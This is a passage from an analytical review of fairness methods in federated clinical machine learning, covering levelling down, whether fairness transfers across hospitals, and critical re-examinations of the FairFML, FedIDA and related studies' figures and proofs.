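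For the task of recognising a healthy X-ray, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute. Both results make sense if the models closed the gap by shifting one group's scores relative to another's, which leaves the ranking within each group intact. X-rays reveal age and sex clearly enough for a model to do this, but a seven-feature logistic regression without gender is much less able to.

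### The argument over levelling down

Model B, which closes the gap by missing more men, is an example of levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue against this with an imagined test for future lung cancer that misses more Black patients than white ones. The developers first reclassify uncertain Black patients as high risk, which causes some unnecessary scans but finds more cancers. When further changes would reduce accuracy too much, a gap remains. They could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but then more white patients would have undetected cancers and no Black patient would be better off.

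Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common methods routinely narrow the gap partly by making performance worse for the advantaged group. Requiring equality doesn't specify the level at which the groups should be equal, so the method settles on the level that reduces accuracy least. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of those. In their demonstrations with two popular fairness toolkits, performance rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. The toolkits' usual reports combined the two rates into a single gap, which hid the fall.

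They are more worried about models that can't distinguish between the groups. Such a model can't target its changes to one group, so it may reduce the gap by getting worse for everyone. They cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate in every group. A penalised logistic regression without gender as an input is close to this case.

Strict egalitarians defend levelling down in principle because they value equality even when nobody gains from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept it as a way to remove an entrenched advantage in competition for something scarce, or as a temporary protest to force a better solution. They doubt that either justification applies to detecting disease, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't reduce another's chance of a diagnosis. But intensive care beds are scarce, so a place one patient loses goes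 to another, and fairness may require that trade.

Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group. For instance, the model might have to find at least 70% of the patients in each group who will recover. Lowering the men's rate would not help meet this requirement.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, offer a partial reply. In their view, comparing groups tests whether the errors that any real system makes fall systematically on one group, and was never meant to determine how much each person should get. A minimum can miss this pattern. A model required to find at least 90% of recovering patients in each group passes if it finds 90% of the women and 100% of the men, though some people would see that difference as an injustice in itself. They concede that enforcing equality still risks levelling down.

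The two positions are closer than they look. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps as a warning sign but object to using them to select a model. Hertweck and colleagues want a separate test of how well people fare. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by requiring both equality and a baseline for each group, so that no group can be levelled down below its baseline.

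A federation could adopt this by adding two conditions to its rule: the true positive rate must not fall in either group by more than a stated amount, and the worse-served group's rate must rise. Model A passes both, while models B and C fail the second. If no candidate passes, it may not be possible to build a more equal model from these features. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that a model with known weaknesses and clear warnings can still help patients, especially where doctors have no other decision support. Using such a model is better than closing the gap by missing more cases among men, provided the hospitals keep working on the women's results.

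### Whether fairness survives at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested their Boston models on X-rays from other institutions. Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over far less reliably. For 16 combinations of task and attribute, they correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps in the new data. The correlation was negative for five combinations and weak for three more. It ranged from 0.98, for gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting collapsed lungs.

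In one case, researchers took a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays and applied it in Boston. At Stanford, the share of ill patients wrongly classified as healthy was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics tended to stay fairer in new settings. These are image models, so the correlations are not estimates for a small clinical risk score. They still show that a hospital can't assume a closed gap will stay closed.

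Whether the gap stays closed at a new hospital depends on how its patients differ. If only the ratio of women to men differs, each group's rates stay the same. If outcome rates differ but patients with a given outcome look the same, the true and false positive rates stay the same, but demographic parity does not hold. For example, if 10% of women and 10% of men recover, a model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups predicts recovery for 20.5% of each. At a hospital where 20% of men but still 10% of women recover, it predicts recovery for 26% of men, which opens a gap of 5.5 points. If the new hospital treats patients differently, so that receiving adrenaline means something different there, any of the gaps can reopen.

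In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) proposed statistical tests to tell such cases apart. In two medical applications, they found that real differences between settings could be more complex than researchers often assume. If the model is linear, the new hospital can do a simpler check by calculating $v$ from its own past patients and multiplying it by the model's weights. This gives the score gap $D$ before the model affects anyone's care.

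The training hospitals can estimate the risk in advance by leaving out one site at a time. The left-out hospital contributed nothing to training, so all its patients can serve as test patients. This increases the number of test patients from 445 to 1,484 and reduces the standard error of the gap in true positive rates from 0.12 to 0.07. The hospitals should also choose λ without the left-out site, or its patients will have influenced the model.

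Suppose six hospitals of this size, each left out in turn, have gaps of 0.10, −0.04, 0.15, 0.03, −0.07 and 0.07. The average is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.084. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.066. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the true gaps. A seventh hospital could therefore easily have a gap of 0.10 or more, although six hospitals give only a rough estimate of this spread.

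Even within one hospital, an overall result can hide differences between groups of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates a new hospital's patients into those who resemble the training patients and those who don't. Performance was markedly worse for the second group, which made up a substantial share of patients at three of the five hospitals in the study. If more women than men fall into that group, the model will perform worse for women at that hospital, even if the penalty closed the gap in training.

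Simulated sites are a weak substitute for this test. Splitting one registry by age or race creates sites with different patients, but it doesn't reproduce differences in how hospitals treat patients and record their data. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% evaluated their methods on data from the field of application. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 467 papers, all of which used retrospective data. A new hospital can instead test the model prospectively by recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, then comparing the groups once the outcomes are known.

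## The cardiac arrest studies

Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested pairwise penalties on the same registry of North American cardiac arrests, so their results are not independent evidence. Li and colleagues published their study of FairFML as a preprint in 2024, which gives more detail than the two-page conference version from MEDINFO 2025 in Taipei. Wu and colleagues followed in 2025 with FedIDA, which adds resampling to the penalty.

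### One registry, four divisions

The registry holds more than 28,000 records from ambulance services. The 7,425 patients who met the criteria were adults whose hearts restarted before they reached hospital and whose records were complete, and 59% were men. A good outcome meant a score of 0, 1 or 2 on the modified Rankin scale at discharge, roughly the range in which people can look after themselves, and 793 patients (10.7%) achieved it. The FairFML model is the logistic regression with seven features described at the start. A "positive" prediction from this model is a prediction of a good outcome.

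Li and colleagues divided this cohort into simulated sites by race and ethnicity and, separately, by age, using four sites and then six for each. In the four-site division by race and ethnicity, the share of white patients ranged from 50% to 83% across sites. In the four-site division by age, the average age ranged from 60 to 70 and the rate of good outcomes from 7.5% to 12.5%. Each site set aside 30% of its patients for testing.

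They compared six models: one trained on the pooled records, one trained by each site on its own records, FedAvg, Per-FedAvg, and each of those two federated methods with FairFML added. The table gives unweighted averages over the sites.

| Measure | Model | Race, 4 sites | Age, 4 sites | Race, 6 sites | Age, 6 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Pooled | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| | Each site alone | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.896 | 0.885 |
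| | FedAvg | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.892 | 0.887 |
| | Per-FedAvg | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| | FairFML (FedAvg) | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| | FairFML (Per-FedAvg) | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| Demographic parity difference | Pooled | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| | Each site alone | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.122 |
| | FedAvg | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.104 | 0.119 |
| | Per-FedAvg | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
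| | FairFML (FedAvg) | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| | FairFML (Per-FedAvg) | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| Equalized odds difference | Pooled | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.155 |
| | Each site alone | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.142 |
| | FedAvg | 0.119 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.146 |
| | Per-FedAvg | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| | FairFML (FedAvg) | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| | FairFML (Per-FedAvg) | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.059 |

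On both fairness measures, every FairFML average is lower than every average for a model without the penalty. The result is consistent, but the four divisions are different splits of the same patients, so they are not four separate confirmations.

The average AUROC fell by 0.005 to 0.015 compared with pooled training, which fits the preprint's description of comparable performance. Some individual sites lost more. At site 2 of the first division, FairFML with FedAvg had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.885 for the pooled model. Two other sites, one in each of the six-site divisions, also lost slightly more than 0.02 with one of the FairFML models. The results have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of these losses are real. They also include no measure of calibration, which is a serious gap for a model that predicts a patient's chance of recovery.

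### How little the sites differ

The sites differ in race or age by design, but they barely differ in anything else. Across all 20 simulated sites, between 84% and 88% of patients received adrenaline, and the average response time was between 5.2 and 5.4 minutes. Real ambulance services vary far more. Each site's own model was also nearly as accurate as the pooled one, so sites gained almost no accuracy by joining the federation.

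The ratio of women to men is also nearly constant across sites, which limits what the study can show about a gender gap. The heterogeneity coefficient from *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* measures how much this ratio varies. The whole cohort has 3,018 women and 4,407 men, a ratio of 0.685. Site 1 of the second division has 568 women and 746 men, a ratio of 0.761. This is 11% above the cohort's ratio and the largest deviation in that division, so the coefficient for demographic parity is 0.11. The coefficient is about 0.05 in the first division and about 0.07 and 0.09 in the six-site divisions.

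A model with a small demographic parity difference at each of these sites will therefore have a small one overall. The tighter limit, half the sum of $|p_k-q_k|$, allows the pooled gap to exceed the largest local gap by only about 0.02 in any of the four divisions. FairFML penalises each site's own gap, which here is nearly the same as penalising the pooled gap. The results provide little evidence about a federation in which one hospital treats mostly women and another mostly men, because the two approaches differ there.

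For true positive rates, the coefficient depends on the ratio of women to men among patients who recovered. Li and colleagues do not report that ratio for each site.

### Where the 65% comes from

The preprint's abstract reports that FairFML improved fairness by up to 65% compared with the centralized model. The 65% figure comes from one comparison in the first division, where the average equalized odds difference was 0.1233 for the centralized model and 0.0436 for FairFML with Per-FedAvg. The other seven reductions in that measure range from 44% to 62%, and the reductions in the demographic parity difference range from 28% to 49%.

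Not all of this improvement comes from the penalty. With the data divided by age into six sites, Per-FedAvg without a penalty had an equalized odds difference of 0.102, compared with 0.155 for the pooled model. Adding FairFML reduced it to 0.059. More than half of the improvement over the pooled model therefore came from personalisation or chance.

The sites are so small that the reduction may be due to chance. More than half of the 65% reduction came from site 3, where the gap fell from 0.220 to 0.034. The 0.220 gap must be in true positive rates, which depend on about 62 patients there, because a gap that large in false positive rates would have produced a demographic parity difference above the site's 0.117.

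FairFML's eight averages, at 0.044 to 0.069, are also oddly low. If both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, sampling error alone would give a perfectly fair model an average equalized odds difference of roughly 0.09 to 0.11 at sites of these sizes. The models without a penalty were mostly not much above that range, so their true gaps may have been small to begin with. One average below that range could easily be luck, but eight, even from overlapping data, suggest that the test patients influenced the choice of model. The preprint mentions no validation set for FairFML's ridge-term search, and the models without a penalty had no comparable search for a small gap.

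The figures behind the 65% have a further problem. At site 2, FairFML with Per-FedAvg has an equalized odds difference of 0.0338 and a ratio of 0.7328. The ratio has to come from the false positive rates, because otherwise the model would find at most 13% of recovering patients, which its AUROC of 0.874 rules out. The higher false positive rate can then be no more than

$$\frac{0.0338}{1-0.7328}=12.6\%$$

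But the demographic parity difference and ratio, 0.0456 and 0.8612, imply that the model predicted recovery for 33% of one gender and 28% of the other. With a false positive rate of 12.6% or less, even a model that identified every recovering patient could predict recovery for 28% of a group only if at least 18% of its patients recovered, and 11.3% of patients at this site did.

So these four numbers cannot describe one set of predictions. The numbers for sites 1 and 3 conflict in the same way. They could be averages over several training runs that differed greatly, or one column could contain a mistake or use a different formula. Until someone reruns the code, the 65% is not a safe estimate of the penalty's effect. The fall in the demographic parity difference, from about 0.11 to 0.06, is better supported because that measure uses all the test patients.

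### Which predictions changed

The demographic parity difference and ratio can also be used to calculate how often each model predicted recovery. These are the rates for FedAvg in the first division, derived from the published figures. They do not show which gender has the higher rate.

| Site | FedAvg: higher and lower rate | FairFML (FedAvg): higher and lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 21% | 29%, 21% |
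| 2 | 35%, 28% | 26%, 23% |
| 3 | 30%, 21% | 34%, 28% |
| 4 | 32%, 20% | 21%, 17% |

At sites 2 and 4, the rates of predicted recovery appear to fall for both women and men. The gap narrowed there because the rate fell more for the gender that had the higher rate before. At site 3, both rates rose. The disadvantaged gender did not generally catch up.

The calculation assumes that each published figure describes a single model rather than an average over runs. It also doesn't determine the threshold, which Li and colleagues do not report. All the models predicted recovery for far more than the 10.7% of patients who recovered, which suggests a threshold well below 0.5. If Li and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, some of these changes could come from the threshold rather than the penalty.

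The rates do not show how many of the lost predictions were correct. Losing correct ones would be dangerous if doctors use the score when deciding whether to continue intensive care.

The published figures for site 3 can be traced back to counts of individual patients. The model this site trained alone has an equalized odds difference of 0.3081 and a ratio of 0.6433. If both come from true positive rates, those rates are 86.4% (38 of 44 patients) and 55.6% (10 of 18). The two groups add up to 62, the number of recovering patients expected in the site's test set. The larger group is presumably the men.

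With those group sizes, the remaining figures fit the following counts best:

| Model at site 3 | Recovering men found, of 44 | Recovering women found, of 18 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38 | 12 | 0.197 |
| FairFML (FedAvg) | 35 | 13 | 0.073 |

Well over half of the gap disappeared because the model found one more woman and three fewer men. It predicted recovery more often in both groups, yet correctly identified two fewer patients overall. Four patients are far too few to prove that FairFML levels down, but the summary figures alone would have given no hint of it. (The close match to whole patients also suggests that these particular figures come from single runs.)

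A supplementary table breaks the gender gap down by race and ethnicity. The equalized odds difference is 0.08 among white patients, 0.16 among Black patients, 0.25 among Hispanic patients and 0.39 among Asian patients. The smaller the group, the larger the gap. The cohort includes only 44 Asian patients with good outcomes, and a 30% test set would contain about 13 of them, so the largest gap may be mostly noise.

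### FedIDA: adding race and resampling

FedIDA combines a pairwise penalty with oversampling, which evens out the cells in each site's training data. Wu and colleagues used the same 7,425 patients but divided them into eight groups by combination of race and gender. They split the cohort into four simulated sites by age and race, and used 70% of each site's data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network.

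This division is a harder test than FairFML's. The share of men ranges from about 46% at one site to 74% at another, so the heterogeneity coefficient for gender is about 0.7. But Wu and colleagues report only averages of the sites' own results, not the gap over all patients, which could differ substantially from the local gaps under this division.

For logistic regression with FedAvg, FedIDA reduced the average demographic parity difference from 0.174 to 0.133 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.180 to 0.136. The AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.856. Results for the neural network changed by similar amounts, with the parity difference falling from 0.164 to 0.122 and the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.851.

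The most useful experiment is the ablation, which tests the two parts of the method separately.

| Penalty strength λ | Oversampling | AUROC | Demographic parity difference | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.885 | 0.174 | 0.180 |
| 2 | No | 0.858 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| 3 | No | 0.851 | 0.139 | 0.150 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.874 | 0.161 | 0.148 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.861 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
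| 2.5 | Yes | 0.855 | 0.131 | 0.134 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.847 | 0.135 | 0.138 |

At λ = 2, the penalty alone lowered AUROC by 0.027 and narrowed the parity difference by 0.018. Oversampling alone lowered AUROC by 0.011 and narrowed the parity difference by 0.013, and it narrowed the gap in false positive rates about twice as much as the penalty did. At λ = 3, the penalty achieved the smaller parity difference, but AUROC was 0.034 below the starting point. In the FairFML experiments, adding the penalty to either federated method never lowered AUROC by more than 0.011 on average. Parity is harder to achieve across eight groups than across two, which may account for much of the difference in AUROC loss. Neither paper's printed formula includes the square that the group penalty needs, so the two methods may not have been minimising the same thing.

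With oversampling, the parity difference and the gap in false positive rates were both slightly larger at λ = 3 than at λ = 2.5, although Wu and colleagues write that the disparities fell steadily as λ rose from 2 to 3. The origin of the λ = 2.5 row is also unclear. Its figures match the main results for FedIDA with Per-FedAvg, but the ablation's baseline is plain FedAvg, and the paper's list of settings gives λ = 2 for that Per-FedAvg model. The difference in results between λ = 2 and λ = 2.5 may therefore reflect the training method as well as the penalty.

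### What oversampling does to the probabilities

Making all the cells the same size raises the outcome rate in the training data from 10.7% to 50%. A model trained on such data multiplies a typical patient's odds of recovery by about eight, so a 10% chance becomes a predicted 48%. Refitting the model's constant would correct this on average but not within each group, because the groups started from different rates. At one site, 19.9% of white men recovered but only 3.9% of white women. Resampling raises both rates to 50%, and a single constant cannot undo that because the odds would have to be divided by 4 for the men and by 25 for the women.

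If the model lacks race and gender as features, it does not learn the full distortion, because it can separate the groups only through features that differ between them. Oversampling still narrows the gap in predictions partly by removing real differences in recovery from the training data. A federation may want this if it believes that the differences reflect worse care. Either way, it needs to know the effect on calibration, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report.

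Resampling also needs at least one real patient to copy, and at one site no Hispanic woman had a good outcome. At the same site, 5.9% of Asian women recovered, probably one woman out of 17. Any synthetic records of Asian women who recovered would be noisy copies of hers, and could be made only if she was in the training data. A 20% test set would contain three or four Asian women from this site, so a single prediction would change their positive rate by 25 to 33 percentage points.

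### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Wu and colleagues also present a theorem that FedIDA makes fairness measures more stable from one test set to another. Greater stability would matter to a hospital if the theorem were true, because unstable measurements are the main obstacle to judging any of these models.

The proof starts from the reasonable idea that a group's positive rate varies less when the group is larger. If the measure changes by at most $L$ times the change in the groups' rates, the variance over test sets with $n_s$ patients in group $s$ is at most

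$$L^2\sum_s\frac{1}{n_s}$$

The proof then assumes that the FedIDA model's test sets have $N_{\text{target}}$ patients in each of the $K$ groups, so the model's limit becomes $L^2K/N_{\text{target}}$. It assumes that the ordinary model's test sets have far fewer patients in their smallest group, and concludes that FedIDA is more stable.

But oversampling changes only the training data. A hospital with 18 recovering women in its test set has the same 18 for both models, so the limit above is also the same. The advantage in the proof comes from testing the two models on different data.

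The proof has a second error, which would remain even with balanced test sets. It treats $L^2/n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, as the least variance that the ordinary model can have, but no such minimum exists. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has a demographic parity difference of zero on every test set, so its variance is zero and no method can lower it.

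The companion theorem, meant to guarantee a smaller gap, has a similar flaw. Its proof assumes that balancing the data lowers the expected gap, then shows that the measured gap is unlikely to be far above that lower value. The proof also evaluates an unchanged model on rebalanced data, whereas FedIDA trains a new one.

The experiments only partly support greater stability. For logistic regression with FedAvg, the standard deviation of the parity difference across sites fell from 0.122 to 0.081 under FedIDA, but the standard deviation of the gap in positive predictive value rose from 0.037 to 0.043. Both figures measure variation between four groups of patients rather than between repeated test sets from one population.

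### Later work

No independent team appears to have repeated either study on another registry. Anyone with access to the registry could use the published code to settle the questions about the square and the conflicting figures. More broadly, the 2026 systematic review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reports that studies in that field still rarely assess fairness or stability across sites formally.

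Later work by some of the same researchers shows how different real sites can be. Duke-NUS, the Singapore medical school where several of them work, describes a model built in Japan from 46,918 cardiac arrest patients to predict brain recovery. In Vietnam, the model correctly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients only about 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing if the figure is an AUROC. Adapting the model to local data raised this to about 80%. No simulated site in the FairFML study showed a difference close to this size, although the Vietnamese cohort had only 243 patients and the comparison measured accuracy, not fairness.

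Some of the FairFML team have since joined a network that could provide a proper test. *Building a Global Research Network for Fair, Accountable, Interpretable, and Responsible AI* (Hong, Liew and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for federated research on emergency care across several continents. The participating sites have identified more than 2 million past records, including over 1.7 million from Singapore General Hospital and over 400,000 from Duke Health in the United States. The core study covers tasks such as predicting hospital admission and planning discharge, and its primary outcomes include calibration and fairness between groups. Hong and colleagues expected to submit the first multi-site results in mid to late 2026.

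Their protocol gives the group-conditional concordance index as an example of a fairness measure. If that index measures ranking within each group, as its name suggests, it would miss the kind of gap FairFML targets, as AUROC does. The network would also need to compare women and men with the same outcome.

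## Evidence from other hospital data

Both cardiac arrest studies drew their simulated sites from one registry. Other researchers have tested fairness methods in federated learning on data from patients with COVID-19, brain haemorrhage or eye disease, and from patients in intensive care. A few of these studies used records from separate hospitals.

Most of the tested methods use something other than a pairwise penalty. Some limit the gap with a constraint, some change how much each hospital or group counts in training, and some train the model so that its internal features do not reveal a patient's race. Success with one of these methods is not evidence that a penalty would work. For example, giving fairer hospitals more weight cannot help when every hospital has the same gap, but a penalty can.

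Two tests come close to a pairwise penalty. EquiFL, the method of Makhija and colleagues, adds the gap between groups' average predictions to each site's loss. Cui, Pan and colleagues, in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021), built a version of FedAvg with a similar penalty at each hospital, as a baseline for their own method. Over all cross pairs, the average difference in predicted probability is simply the gap between the two groups' averages:

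$$\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{i\in\text{women},\,j\in\text{men}}(p_i-p_j)=\bar p_1-\bar p_2$$

A penalty on this gap is therefore a pairwise penalty that also counts pairs with different outcomes.

### How often studies measure fairness

Mir and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024, and 32 of them (84%) addressed fairness in some form. That share overstates how common this is in federated health research, because the review included only studies that discussed ethical issues. It also counted a substantial discussion of equity as addressing fairness, even if the study measured nothing. Only four studies looked at combined groups such as Black women.

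The most popular way to reduce gaps between patient groups was adversarial training, which trains the model to prevent a second model from predicting the patient's group. Methods aimed at patient groups reduced disparities by 30% to 70% and often lowered accuracy by 2% to 8%. These ranges combine different measures and datasets, so they don't reliably predict the results for any particular federation.

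### One hospital split at random

A random split is the mildest test because the simulated sites differ only by chance. In *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023) divided 14,857 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital at random among five simulated sites. Their model predicted deaths during the stay, and they compared five racial and ethnic groups.

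Their method trains a second classifier at each site to predict a patient's race from the network's internal features, and trains the network to predict death while making that classifier fail. The server then gives more weight to sites with smaller gaps. They repeated the experiment with an uneven split, in which some sites had no Asian or Hispanic patients. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the true positive rate across the five groups.

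| Split | Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread between groups | Lowest group's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Each site alone | 74.3 | 0.088 | 0.63 |
| | FedAvg | 76.6 | 0.051 | 0.69 |
| | FairFed | 76.0 | 0.035 | 0.75 |
| | Fairness-weighted averaging | 76.4 | 0.034 | 0.73 |
| Uneven | Each site alone | 74.4 | 0.110 | 0.64 |
| | FedAvg | 77.1 | 0.049 | 0.74 |
| | FairFed | 76.5 | 0.034 | 0.76 |
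| | Fairness-weighted averaging | 76.4 | 0.033 | 0.78 |

Every row includes the adversarial training, so the table doesn't show whether it helped. The sites gained most from joining the federation, before the server took fairness into account. Chang and Shokri found the opposite for income, where FedAvg widened the average gap.

The remaining differences are hard to separate from chance. The cohort has 336 Asian patients, or about 67 in each of the five test sets, and only those who died count towards the true positive rate. Even if half of the Asian patients had died, random variation in this group alone would produce a spread of about 0.03.

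The weighting rule also carries a risk for individual hospitals. With $F_k$ as the gap at site $k$, the server updates the site's weight in each round and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k+\beta\left(\max_iF_i-F_k\right)$$

The site with the largest gap gains no weight, so its share falls whenever other sites gain. Suppose five sites start with equal weights, one with a gap of 0.03 and four with gaps of 0.08. With $\beta=2.5$, the fairest site has 29% of the weight after one round and, if the gaps stayed the same, would have 75% after ten. The model would then depend mostly on one hospital's patients, and that hospital's small gap might be due to chance.

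Poulain and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2.5 reduced the spread from 0.051 to 0.030 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. At $\beta=5$, both fairness and accuracy were poor, probably because the weights swung too much between rounds. They did not examine results at individual sites, and they acknowledge that some sites may have done worse.

### Sites built from patients' characteristics

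The uneven split hardly changed the results for the federated models, but all the patients still came from one hospital.

Poulain and colleagues also built two federations of five American states, using artificial health records generated by a program called Synthea. In the one with the most populous states, their method reduced the spread from 0.102 to 0.052 compared with FedAvg, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. In the one with demographically dissimilar states, the spread fell from 0.064 to 0.031. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Design of a Blockchain-Enabled, Federated Learning Platform for Algorithmic Fairness*, also used machine-generated data, at five simulated medical centres that resampled their patients to balance the groups. Because both experiments used artificial data, they can't show how a fairness method affects real patients.

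#### COVID-19 and the worst-served group

Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, used records from 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19, divided artificially among sites. Their method, FedUFO, gives more weight to groups that the model serves badly. If group $g$ has weight $\lambda_g$ and loss $v_g$, the new weight is proportional to $\lambda_ge^{\gamma v_g}$, where $\gamma$ is a step size. For two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\gamma=1$, the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A separate limit sets how far the weights can move from equality. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and with no limit the method optimizes only for the worst-served group.

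The next table compares models that predict death, with race as the sensitive attribute.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equal opportunity gap | Lowest group's true positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | 66.2 | 0.265 | 39.9 |
| Each site alone | 57.5 | 0.300 | 12.2 |
| FedAvg | 62.3 | 0.318 | 36.1 |
| FairFed | 59.3 | 0.211 | 49.8 |
| FedUFO | 61.5 | 0.160 | 61.6 |

FedUFO halved the gap compared with FedAvg and lost less than a point of accuracy. The worst-served group gained 25 points. If the gap is the highest group's true positive rate minus the lowest, the highest rate rose too, from about 68% to 78%, so the method did not level down. Yet accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the model found more of the deaths by also predicting death for more of the survivors. (The printed formula for the gap conditions on the prediction instead of the outcome. This is probably a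 slip in notation, but if it is literal, the gap measures something else.)

A more striking figure in the same study compares accuracy for patients who died with accuracy for patients who survived, rather than accuracy across patient groups. FedUFO reduced this "attribute-level" disparity, in which the attribute is the outcome, from 0.260 to 0.017 on the COVID-19 data. Zhang and colleagues describe 82.67% and 45.89% as FedAvg's false negative and false positive rates, but these must be accuracies. If they were error rates, the model could be right for at most 54% of patients, and its reported accuracy is 64.4%.

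In *Fair Federated Survival Analysis*, Rahman and Purushotham (2025) apply a related idea to models that predict how long patients survive. They penalise the worst errors across subpopulations above a specified size and report fairer and more accurate predictions than existing federated survival methods. Pairwise penalties are harder to apply to survival data because, if a patient leaves the study after one year, nobody knows whether that patient had the same outcome as one who died after two years. Rahman and Purushotham replace incomplete outcomes with estimated values before training, and a penalty on same-outcome pairs would need a similar step.

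#### A local penalty on health insurance data

Makhija and colleagues tested EquiFL's penalty on about 51,000 patients in the Heritage Health dataset. They divided the patients among five simulated sites with very different distributions of the sensitive attribute. The model predicted the Charlson index, which indicates a patient's chance of surviving ten years.

For gender, the average local gap in positive predictions was already small with FedAvg, at 0.04. With EquiFL it was 0.03, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.5%. For age, the gap fell from 0.45 with FedAvg to 0.33 with EquiFL, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 79.0%.

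The change for age is larger, but it may not be an improvement. Older patients are less likely to survive ten years, so accurate predictions should differ by age. A penalty that compares only patients with the same outcome would suit this task better. The comparison with FairFed is also doubtful, because all of FairFed's figures for age, including the standard deviations, are identical to FedAvg's. Either FairFed had no effect or the table repeats a row.

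### One organisation with several locations

Dividing patients by real location creates more convincing sites than dividing them artificially, even when one organisation collected all the data. Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, studied 7,272 adults insured by Maccabi, an Israeli health fund. They treated Greater Tel Aviv (2,357 patients) and the rest of the country (4,915) as two sites. The model predicted which patients would need a third line of treatment within two years.

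The study used no fairness penalty. It compared federated regression with regression on pooled records and found nearly the same results. The two models had 23 of 24 predictors in common, and their coefficients differed by less than 0.01 on average. Both had an AUROC of about 0.65. Differences between groups in the share of cases missed were also similar in the two models, although the study did not test them statistically.

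This agreement follows from the method. In each round, the sites send the first and second derivatives of their losses to the server, which adds them up. The sums equal the derivatives on the pooled records, so the federated and pooled models are the same apart from small differences in which predictors are selected. Any gap in the pooled model will therefore also appear in the federated one.

Adding a pooled group penalty to this procedure would be simple. The first derivative of $\lambda(v\cdot w)^2$ is $2\lambda(v\cdot w)v$ and its second derivative is $2\lambda vv^\top$. Once the server has $v$, it can add both terms without changing the hospitals' computations.

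#### Five imaging sites

Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, trained models to outline bones on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that collected images at five sites. They used 761 hip and 707 knee images, one per patient, and kept each site's images separate in training. Racial makeup differed sharply between sites, with Black patients making up 157 of 213 hip patients at site A and 5 of 129 at site B.

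They tested several changes to training, none of them a group penalty. In curriculum learning, each site starts with a fifth of its images, balanced by race and gender, and adds the easier remaining images first. A progressive loss gives more weight later in training to images the model outlines badly. Other methods change how the server weights the sites. In the table, overlap measures agreement with the correct outline from 0 to 1, and the gap is the difference in average overlap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

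| Local training | Averaging by the server | Hip: overlap, gap | Knee: overlap, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FedAvg | 0.898, 0.0093 | 0.912, 0.0086 |
| Standard | FedAvg with privacy noise | 0.913, 0.0051 | 0.910, 0.0053 |
| Standard | Noise, more weight to fairer sites | 0.892, 0.0136 | 0.924, 0.0126 |
| Curriculum and progressive loss | FedAvg | 0.974, 0.0004 | 0.948, 0.0011 |
| Curriculum and progressive loss | More weight to accurate sites, without outliers | 0.976, 0.0005 | 0.973, 0.0003 |

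With standard training, giving fairer sites more weight widened the gap for both joints. The added noise is an unlikely cause, because the gap was smaller with noise alone than with plain FedAvg. More likely, the sites can't measure their own fairness reliably. Site B has only five Black hip patients in total, too few for a reliable fairness score, yet the server uses that score to set the site's weight.

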